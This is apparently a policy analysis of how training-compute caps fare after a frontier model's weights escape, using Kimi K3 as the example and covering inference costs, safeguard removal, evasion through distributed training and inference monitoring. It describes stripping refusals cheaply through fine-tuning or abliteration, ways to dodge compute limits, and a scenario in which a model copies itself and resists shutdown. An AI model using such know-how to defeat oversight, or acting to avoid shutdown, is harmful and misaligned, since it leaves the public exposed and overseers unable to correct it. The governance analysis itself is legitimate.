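Eight B300 chips are enough to run Kimi K3. Beyond that minimum, the number of chips determines how much work the model can do. A server with one copy of the weights can handle many sessions (separate conversations or tasks) at once. The chips read weights from memory to write a token, and one reading can serve several sessions. As the server takes on more sessions, each one slows down, but total output rises.

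The company OpenZeka measured how fast Kimi K3 generates text on a single server with eight B300 GPUs. With one session, the server generated 101 tokens a second. With 64 sessions at once, it generated 27 tokens (roughly 20 words) a second for each, or about 1,730 tokens a second in total.

The table applies the 64-session figure to a holder with 64 chips and one with 10,000. The rent is based on the $53.92 an hour that the cloud company Spheron charged in November 2026 for spare capacity on eight B300s.

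| | 64 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights in memory | 8 | 1,250 |
| Sessions at once | 512 | 80,000 |
| Tokens written per second | 13,800 | 2.2 million |
| Tokens written per day | 1.2 billion | 187 billion |
| Rent per day | $10,400 | $1.6 million |

These figures depend on the setup. vLLM ran Kimi K3 at 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips by having a small helper model guess several tokens ahead for K3 to check together. This method helps a holder who wants one task done quickly, but it can slow down a busy server. In OpenZeka's test with 64 sessions, it cut the speed of each from 27 tokens a second to 11.

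SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives a much higher figure, 6,083 tokens a second for each B300. But it comes from coding work and also counts the text the model reads, so it doesn't show how many sessions a holder could run.

With 512 sessions, a criminal group could attempt break-ins around the clock, but it could not run a large online service. Even 80,000 sessions are few by industry standards. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models.

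Rules that cover only training leave both holders free to run the model. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would at least require them to keep their chips in monitored facilities, since both clusters are well above its 16-chip limit. Inspectors there would mainly look for illegal training, so they would also need rules about which models an owner may run.

### Ord's argument about running costs

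If running a model is expensive enough, stealing it may not save the thief much. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, imagines that training compute levels off at about GPT-4's level while developers use 100 times as much inference on each task. A thief would avoid the cost of training, which falls about fourfold a year for a model of that level, but would still pay for all the inference. A given set of chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. For anyone who uses the model as heavily as a leading company does, inference would be most of the total cost.

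Ord gives a simple formula for the compute a model uses over its lifetime. Leaving out the later stages of training, it is:

C ≈ ND + dNI

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions people ask, and I the number of tokens in each answer. The first term is training compute and the second is inference compute. A thief avoids the training compute, which is D / (D + dI) of the total. The table uses Ord's rough figure of 10^13 training tokens.

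| Questions asked | Share saved at 1,000 tokens per answer | Share saved at 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 50% | 1% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula leaves out constants. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so the real savings would be somewhat larger.

Ord's argument therefore applies to a thief who wants to compete with OpenAI, but not to one who wants only a thousand answers. Ord accepts this. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), says only that heavy inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, and adds that some kinds of misuse could become more likely. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks, and if extra inference improves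 performance, more models become good enough to help.

Hacking also takes few runs of a model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65, though no public model completed the attack. In July, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

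If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and costs £65, an attacker needs 22 attempts, costing £1,430 in total, for a 90% chance of at least one success. This is a rough illustration, because the two figures come from separate reports and the simulated network was weakly defended, but costs on this scale would not deter a criminal group. The Centre also found that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

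### The fall in inference prices

Ord's argument also depends on inference remaining expensive. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at about 0.04 cents a question. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, they would offset Ord's hundredfold increase in inference in less than two years.

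Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, had estimated that prices fall more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. It warned that tests may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on a larger model's outputs do especially well on tests and tend to be less reliable elsewhere. Even at these rates, falling prices would cancel out the hundredfold increase in two to three years.

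However, someone who holds only one stolen model does not benefit from the whole fall in prices. Epoch AI attributes the fall to smaller models that match older large ones, models that need fewer tokens to reach an answer, better software for running models, and cheaper chips. The first two mostly require a new model. The holder of old weights does benefit from better software and cheaper chips, but chips probably account for little of the fall, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing fell only about a sixth as fast.

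Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because new frontier models are cheaper to run as well as better. This is a good point about commercial competition, but a criminal might still prefer an old and expensive model because the developer of the new one can refuse requests and close accounts.

Ord's argument is strongest for long tasks at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given level of performance fell, and *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* describes Ord's later argument that the cost of AI agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. A thief would therefore have to pay a lot to run thousands of long projects on a newly stolen frontier model. The cost would fall as chips and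 software improved, and the thief could avoid much of it by switching to a cheaper open model once one was good enough.

### Getting more ability from the same weights

A holder can also use more compute at inference to make a weak model perform like a stronger one. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. A model that complied with a cap on training compute could therefore perform like one trained far above the cap.

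The evidence so far is less alarming. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the idea on published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, as part of a fellowship at the institute that proposed the 10^24 ban. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every level of inference, and extra inference eventually stopped helping. Cutting training compute tenfold required about 25 times as much inference to compensate, which agrees with Ord's rule. But in the paper's example, the models used 1.6 million and 111,300 tokens, a factor of only about 14.

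The point at which extra inference stops helping has generally risen over time. A regulator that sets a training cap should therefore account for some gain from inference, though probably not a thousandfold gain in effective training compute.

### Removing safeguards

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes how it responds but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so someone who holds the weights can undo the refusals without having to rebuild the model's abilities. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The holder can briefly fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies, or make a single edit to the weights without further training. The edit, known as abliteration, removes a pattern in the model's internal calculations that is linked to refusing.

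*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the earlier experiments. One team needed less than $200 of computing for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Another team needed only about 100 examples.

Holders now routinely remove models' safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have shared thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Some holders may not need to remove anything. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests.

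Gomes objects that closed models have the same weakness. Researchers compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights leaves the basic problem unsolved. The objection holds for any developer that sells fine-tuning without supervision. But a developer can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and withdraw it, and can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's computer.

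### How small these training runs are

Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token, which puts such fine-tuning far below any threshold. For Kimi K3, the estimate counts only the 104 billion parameters the model uses for each token. The table compares several runs with the limit of 10^23 operations that Scher and colleagues propose for fine-tuning, the strictest limit of its kind. The row for $200 of computing assumes that an A100 chip costs $2 an hour and never idles.

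| Training run | Operations | Fraction of the 10^23 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 100 examples of 1,000 tokens | 6 × 10^16 | 1/1,600,000 |
| Kimi K3, 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 6 × 10^17 | 1/160,000 |
| $200 of A100 time | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1/900 |
| Kimi K3, one billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 | 1/160 |

A holder could fine-tune Kimi K3 on about 160 billion tokens before reaching the limit, enough to add new skills as well as remove refusals. Removing refusals by abliteration requires no training run.

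Lowering the limit would not solve this. A single A100 performs 6 × 10^17 operations in about half an hour, although it could not hold the whole model, so a limit low enough to catch the 1,000-example run would also catch students and hobbyists. The chip controls that Gomes favours could include verifiable logs of training runs and a cap on the computing available for unlogged work, but they would go beyond regulating training alone.

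### Defences built into the weights

Since a holder can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* assesses the main options. Its ratings are the best guesses of the institute's safeguards researchers.

| Defence | How it works | UK AISI's assessment |
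|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training | One of the two most important measures; can resist hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than later defences |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | The developer trains the model to resist harmful changes | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples |
| Separate content filters | Another program blocks dangerous requests or answers | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unskilled users |
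| Watermarked weights | A hidden pattern identifies the model | Possible to evade with some effort, but useful for tracing |
| Full-access audits | Testers fine-tune the model themselves to find the worst it can do | The other most important measure; informs the decision to release |

Filtering training data works best because fine-tuning can easily bring back a skill the model already has, but has to teach it a subject it never learned. Filtering can also take little compute. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the compute later spent on training, although it threw out many harmless documents.

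Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced several models' knowledge of biological risks, but that one version of filtering had no useful effect on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but much less well for narrow topics or habits such as rudeness. It may also be a poor fit for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

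*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that even when filtering succeeds, users can put the missing knowledge back through the prompt if the model is good at learning from the text it is given. A holder with the right documents could therefore get around some of the filtering without any training. A developer also has to filter before training, so if it filters only the models it plans to publish, its closed models, which are the ones a thief would want, remain fully capable.

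Researchers therefore want to delete dangerous abilities after training, a process called unlearning. The *Framework* reports that unlearning has so far tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that attackers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

*Selective Capability Removal* tested several such methods on public models in 2026, using recalling facts and running code as harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. None of the methods met all three requirements: working after the developer had found a dangerous ability, surviving both hostile fine-tuning and abliteration, and leaving other skills intact.

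Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make this require a lot of compute. If a defence forced an attacker to use 10^23 operations, the strictest training-compute rules could cover the attack, but attackers can undo current defences with far less compute.

### Using the model for AI research

An escaped model could also help its holder find better training methods. UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes how developers already use AI this way. Agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

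A holder could use the model in a similar loop:

1. Ask many sessions for ways to improve a training method.
2. Have them write the code and test each idea on a small model.
3. Keep the ideas that reduce the compute needed for a given score.
4. Repeat, then use the improved method to train a large model.

The holder of escaped weights can use the model to think and write code. This is inference, which rules that cover only training do not restrict. Testing the resulting ideas requires training runs, but each can be small enough to go undetected. Only the final training run has to be large, and better methods reduce the compute it needs.

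If the compute needed to train a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that now takes 10^26 operations would fit under a cap of 10^24 in about two and a half years. Doubling the speed of research across the whole field would cut this to about 15 months, but one holder of escaped weights could hardly achieve that alone.

Ord describes another route, called iterated distillation and amplification. The holder lets a model think for a long time, trains it to give the improved answers quickly, and repeats the process with the better model. AlphaGo Zero, an AI system that DeepMind built to play the board game Go, learned this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible moves, and then trained on the results. After 36 hours, it was better than the earlier version that had trained for months and beaten the world champion Lee Sedol.

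Every game of Go has a clear winner, so the result always showed which games the system should learn from. Most research has no such score, and Ord thinks the method could stall with language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that cheap inference has created the conditions for the method, but cannot tell from public data whether any developer is using it. If a holder of the weights tried it, each round would include a training run, and a regulator would have to add up the compute used in every round to find the total.

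### Evidence on the speed-up

The best evidence for a large effect comes from METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

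An October test by Epoch AI points to the opposite conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best effort achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The test covers only one technique, so it is a weak basis for a general estimate.

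Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, notice when an agent has gone wrong and have many chips for experiments. In Epoch AI's test, the agents had to manage a whole project alone. A state with good researchers would be more like Anthropic, and would probably gain something from a stolen frontier model. A criminal group without such researchers would be closer to the conditions of Epoch AI's test and would probably gain little from one.

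The number of chips a holder has also limits its research. Suppose each of the two holders of Kimi K3 uses half its chips to run the model and half for experiments. The smaller holder could run 256 sessions and would have 32 chips for training. At the speed of the older A100, those 32 chips would need more than three years to finish a training run of 10^24 operations. B300s are several times faster, but they would still need months. The larger holder could run 40,000 sessions and would have 5,000 chips for training. Even at the A100's speed, those 5,000 chips could finish the same run in just over a week.

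## What training controls still achieve after weights escape

After a frontier model's weights escape, training rules can't stop the new holders from running the model, but the rules can still keep most people from training a better one. How much that helps depends on what the government wanted the rules to achieve and on who now has the weights.

### What survives each kind of escape

The table covers five aims under each of three kinds of escape. It assumes a strict regime, in which rival states have agreed to cap training compute.

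| Aim | Secret theft by one state | Leak to a limited group | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting who has the ability | Mostly holds, with one unauthorised holder | Holds only if authorities find the group early | Fails for this model |
| Preserving safeguards | Fails for the thief's copy | Fails for the group's copies | Fails for anyone who wants them gone |
| Slowing the next generation | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Mostly holds, unless the model is very good at AI research |
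| Giving society time to prepare | Holds against criminals, but nobody knows about the thief | A short time, if somebody reports the leak | No time for this ability, some for the next |
| Assuring rival states | Seems to hold until the victim finds out | Weaker, since any state might have a copy | Holds for training, which inspectors can still check |

After a model's weights escape, training controls remain most effective at slowing the next generation of models, because having the weights does not give anyone the chips to train a successor. They are least effective at preserving safeguards, since anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals very cheaply.

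A secret theft does the most damage to trust, even though it spreads the model's abilities the least. Inspections of the thief's data centers would still find no illegal training, which might falsely reassure the victim. Once the victim learns of the theft, it has to wonder what else the thief has taken. After a public release, every government can download the model, so none gains a secret advantage from it, but criminals can download it too.

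*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting states withdraw from an agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. This figure is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. A state with stolen weights doesn't have to build anything first. But the state it stole from normally has the same model, so the four months would matter mainly if the thief were using the model to develop better training methods.

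Reporting rules lose less of their value when weights escape. The government still has the developer's test results, and defenders can use them to learn what the new holders can do with the model. This helps somewhat after a leak or a release, but not after a theft that nobody has noticed.

### How much time an escape costs

A fixed cap keeps an ability out of reach only for a while, because better methods reduce the compute that the ability requires. An escape therefore brings forward something that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose that a model took R operations to train, that the cap is K, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement is R / g^t. It reaches the cap when

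t = ln(R / K) / ln(g)

For a model trained with 10^26 operations and a cap of 10^24, R / K is 100, and ln(100) is about 4.6. If g is 6, ln(g) is about 1.8, so t is about 2.6 years. After that, developers could train an equally capable model without exceeding the cap. The escape therefore makes that capability available at most 2.6 years earlier than the cap would have allowed, or at most 1.6 years earlier if the weights escape a year after training.

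The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, looked at three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods with different amounts of compute. They fitted the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, and among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

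This result depends heavily on k, which the researchers could estimate from only four models per family. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance of the true figure being between 2× and 50×, and cautions that the guess might change from one day to the next. The post behind the 60× figure, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gets 16× when it uses the median instead of a weighted average. It forecasts about 20× for the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

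The table applies the formula to these rates and to a slow one from Rahman, who assumes training methods would improve by only 50% a year under a treaty that also restricted research.

| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Source of the rate | Years until the model fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rahman, with restrictions on research | 11.4 |
| 3 | Barnett, lowest estimate cited | 4.2 |
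| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 |
| 20 | *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, author's expectation | 1.5 |
| 60 | Barnett, highest estimate cited | 1.1 |

Without restrictions on research, one to four years is a reasonable range. The top row implies that the better an agreement is at slowing research, the more it loses when the weights escape, because it would otherwise have kept the ability out of reach for longer.

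### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that the cap never changes. If governments halved the cap every year while methods improved sixfold a year, the gap would close by a factor of only 3 a year and the delay would be 4.2 years. Barnett thinks governments would have to lower the cap if dangerous models came within reach of it. They could not keep lowering it forever, because a cap would be useless if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

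It also assumes that g stays constant, although faster research would raise g. This may already be happening, since METR found that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can't fully check that finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

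Progress may also be slower below the cap than above it, because some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. In experiments described by Epoch AI, replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer cut the computation needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. From these experiments, researchers estimated a yearly improvement of only 2.23-fold for runs of 10^23 operations. At that rate the delay would be 5.7 years, although the experiments never went above 10^18 operations.

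Copying has the opposite effect. The sixfold estimate deliberately excludes distilled models, which can reach an ability with much less compute. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the ability of the model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute. A saving that large would remove about two of the 2.6 years.

The starting figure of 10^26 may be too high for some frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that some of the company's 2026 models took markedly less. A model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would fit under the cap after about 20 months at the sixfold rate. McCandlish also said that a 10^26 threshold misses some strong models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June.

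*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since small, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. The reply is fair, but a regulator still can't assume that a very capable model needs 10^26 operations.

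Training a model that fits under the cap takes data, skilled staff and months of work, so the real delay is probably somewhat longer than the formula gives. For specialised models, there may be no delay. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and that similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. Even the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would not monitor a training run that small.

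Governments could also limit something other than compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. Unlike a compute limit, this one would not loosen as training methods improved. But Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, does not affect this loss. A developer could therefore use it to make a model much more capable without changing the model's pretraining loss.

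### Why an escaped model falls behind

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance than before. Large developers benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they can stay ahead while others catch up to where the large developers were a year earlier.

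An escaped model benefits from neither effect, because its weights don't change unless the holder trains it further. The table shows how it would compare with newly trained models if methods improved sixfold a year. Each figure is the number of operations that would have been needed to produce the same ability with the methods available on the day of the escape.

| Years since the escape | Escaped model | Newest model if runs of 10^26 continue | Newest model under a global cap of 10^24 |
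|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

If large training runs continue, the escaped model soon falls far behind newer ones. But it keeps the abilities it had when it escaped, so a flaw in hospital software that it could find then remains a danger until somebody fixes it.

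In some fields, defenders gain little from having the better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

### How a global cap affects defenders

The last column of the table shows how a cap also limits defenders. For about 2.6 years after the escape, every new model that complies with the cap is weaker than the one criminals may have. Defenders can use the original model if its developer still runs it, which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would normally allow, but they can't train a better one.

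The cap also removes the main reason large developers stay ahead, which is that they can outspend everyone else on training. Under Heim and Koessler's assumptions, computing for a run of 10^24 operations costs only about $700,000. Many organisations can afford that, so a company with billions of dollars would have little advantage over them beyond its private data and methods.

Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect in tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving the leaders little to gain, and smaller groups caught up. Better methods keep raising what developers can achieve under a compute cap, so the cap is not quite a ceiling, but it narrows the gap between leaders and followers in much the same way.

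A government or large company can run far more copies of a model than a criminal group with one server, and Pilz and colleagues think this advantage could still help defenders near a ceiling. It should help most with work they can divide up, such as searching millions of programs for flaws.

A government could let a few licensed developers exceed the cap for defensive work. This would restore the defenders' lead but also create a more capable model whose weights could escape.

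Despite these drawbacks, a cap would still slow AI progress substantially. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, the researchers expect better methods alone to add about 0.3 points a year. A cap would therefore cut the pace almost in half, after an initial drop of about 0.8 points from the hundredfold cut in compute. If McCandlish is right that better algorithms account for much of the recent progress, the pace would fall by less. Finke also expects AI to keep improving under a cap, through better data and algorithms.

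After a model's weights escape, a cap on training compute still restricts the training of new models, but it also slows the development of better defences against the escaped one. Whether the cap is worth keeping depends on whether a government fears the escaped model more than models that nobody has trained yet.

### Restraint, adaptation and resilience

Barnett is mostly concerned with models that nobody has trained yet. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost irreversible, and it would be worse still if the model could operate without people. Such a model might find its own computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers responses as extreme as setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground. Even that might fail, because some data centers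 have shielding.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that dangerous abilities will spread and wants governments to use the time before then to prepare. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when the leading developers first achieve an ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rely less on delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and that a single failure can defeat them. They would rather make society resilient, with defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

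Barnett's best reply to Toner is that preparing for the worst models may be impossible, and that nobody will know when time is running out. Barnett finds no clear "points of no return" and thinks people may recognise one only after passing it. Barnett could answer Kapoor and Narayanan that resilience means absorbing harm and recovering from it, which is impossible after human extinction.

Toner can reply to Barnett that permanent restraint becomes more intrusive every year, because governments would have to control smaller and smaller computers as the compute required for a dangerous model falls. Toner's best point against Kapoor and Narayanan is that good defences take years to build, so even a brittle barrier is useful if it lasts long enough for laboratories to develop a vaccine or for hospitals to replace old software.

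Kapoor and Narayanan also have a strong reply to Barnett. If one escape can ruin a plan, a society that has relied on it and neglected other defences is in serious trouble when that escape happens. They could tell Toner that governments don't need to wait for a particular ability to appear, because secure software and early detection of epidemics also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

Toner's approach depends on containment. If a developer publishes its weights on the day it finishes a model, there is no buffer. The delay formula gives the longest buffer that a cap can provide, and the actual buffer can be shorter if the weights spread early.

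For ordinary cyberattacks, Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, is more convincing than Barnett, since defenders can repair most of the damage and learn from it. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, but some defences still do not depend on who has which model. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who already knows how to make a pathogen. If a model could cause human extinction, only Barnett's approach offers much protection, and it has to work before the weights escape. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such models are likely, which calculations about compute cannot settle.

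Governments could limit training for a fixed period, as Finke proposes, while a new international organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. One possible condition is progress in AI safety research and in society's ability to cope with attacks and economic upheaval. This progress is hard to measure, and companies that want to train larger models would have a reason to exaggerate it.

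The work also needs money and legal authority. Pilz and colleagues expect that large developers may not build defences on their own, so governments might have to pay for them. An automated defence against hackers may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. Protecting people from manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages, which many would reasonably refuse.

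### Monitoring inference as a fallback

If a dangerous model has escaped, a government can try to control the chips that run it. Barnett describes two methods. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. Either method would require moving even small clusters into monitored facilities if they could run the model.

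Limiting hidden copies of an escaped model requires much more complete chip tracking than a training cap does. Suppose there are five million AI chips in the world and a secret frontier training run takes at least 10,000. A regulator who tracks more than 99.8% of the chips leaves too few for the run. But if the escaped model can run on eight chips, as Kimi K3 can, the untracked 0.2% could still run 1,250 copies. To keep hidden copies below ten, the regulator would have to track all but about 80 chips.

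Some of this would be easier if governments began before any weights escaped. Barnett recommends that new chips report their location and stop working if someone disables the reporting, and that small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips. Neither measure would help much with the chips people already own. As a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let rivals check, but they would also lose the benefits of harmless models.

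Approving models one by one would also be a huge task. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 200,000 derivative models, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*. Because owners can easily alter their copies, an inspector would have to tell harmless derivatives from disguised copies of the forbidden model.

Ansari's taxonomy, from September 2026, is the most systematic study of what is feasible. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI as people use it, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of the 20, a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. This means only that the components exist, not that a regulator could rely on them against someone determined to cheat.

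Ansari's results for such people are much worse. The mechanisms work only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model, but controls on the platform that hosts it can survive. A second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings, agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

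After an escape, the regulator is often trying to stop the same organisation that is running the model. The taxonomy's good ratings therefore apply mainly to holders who rent chips from a cloud company. The company can check customers' identities, keep records and close accounts, which could limit how many copies a criminal group runs. Ansari treats consumer hardware and independently hosted open models as gaps in coverage, and these are the obvious places to run an escaped model.

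Monitoring inference also intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training does. Training inspectors examine a small number of very large projects, while inference monitors may see what millions of people ask, including questions about their health or their employer. Governments might accept this for a model that could kill a great many people, but they would have to build the monitoring system before they knew whether they needed it.

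### Training across many small sites

A developer can also evade a cap while every model's weights are still secure, by dividing a training run among many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the clusters then exchange compressed summaries of their changes and combine them. They communicate so seldom that an ordinary internet connection is fast enough.

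Rahman simulated such runs under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, with each site just small enough to go unmonitored. The sites were connected at 100 megabits per second and had up to two years to finish a run.

| Operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations for an equally good model in one efficient cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
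| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

A developer can cheaply evade the proposed ban at 10^24 operations by using small sites, but matching a frontier model this way is expensive. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient, which wastes almost four fifths of the compute in the largest run.

Evasion gets cheaper as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations would need only 6.4 × 10^24 after about 18 months. The $31 million network could then train an equally capable model, about a year before that training would fit under the cap. A run that lasted many months would take up much of that year and give employees and neighbours more time to report it.

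The estimates are least certain at the top of the range. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the largest simulated run. Rahman also assumes that evaders have enough good training text, but they may not.

Barnett rates distributed training as difficult to reverse, but less so than the release of a dangerous model. Until a secret run is finished, authorities can find its sites and seize the chips. Rahman doubts that limits on internet speed or searches of internet traffic would reveal the sites, since each can use less bandwidth than an average American household has. A chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are more promising. Rahman would also require owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, even if their computing power is modest. That rule would help against escaped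 weights too, because running a large model at a useful speed requires the same kind of cluster.
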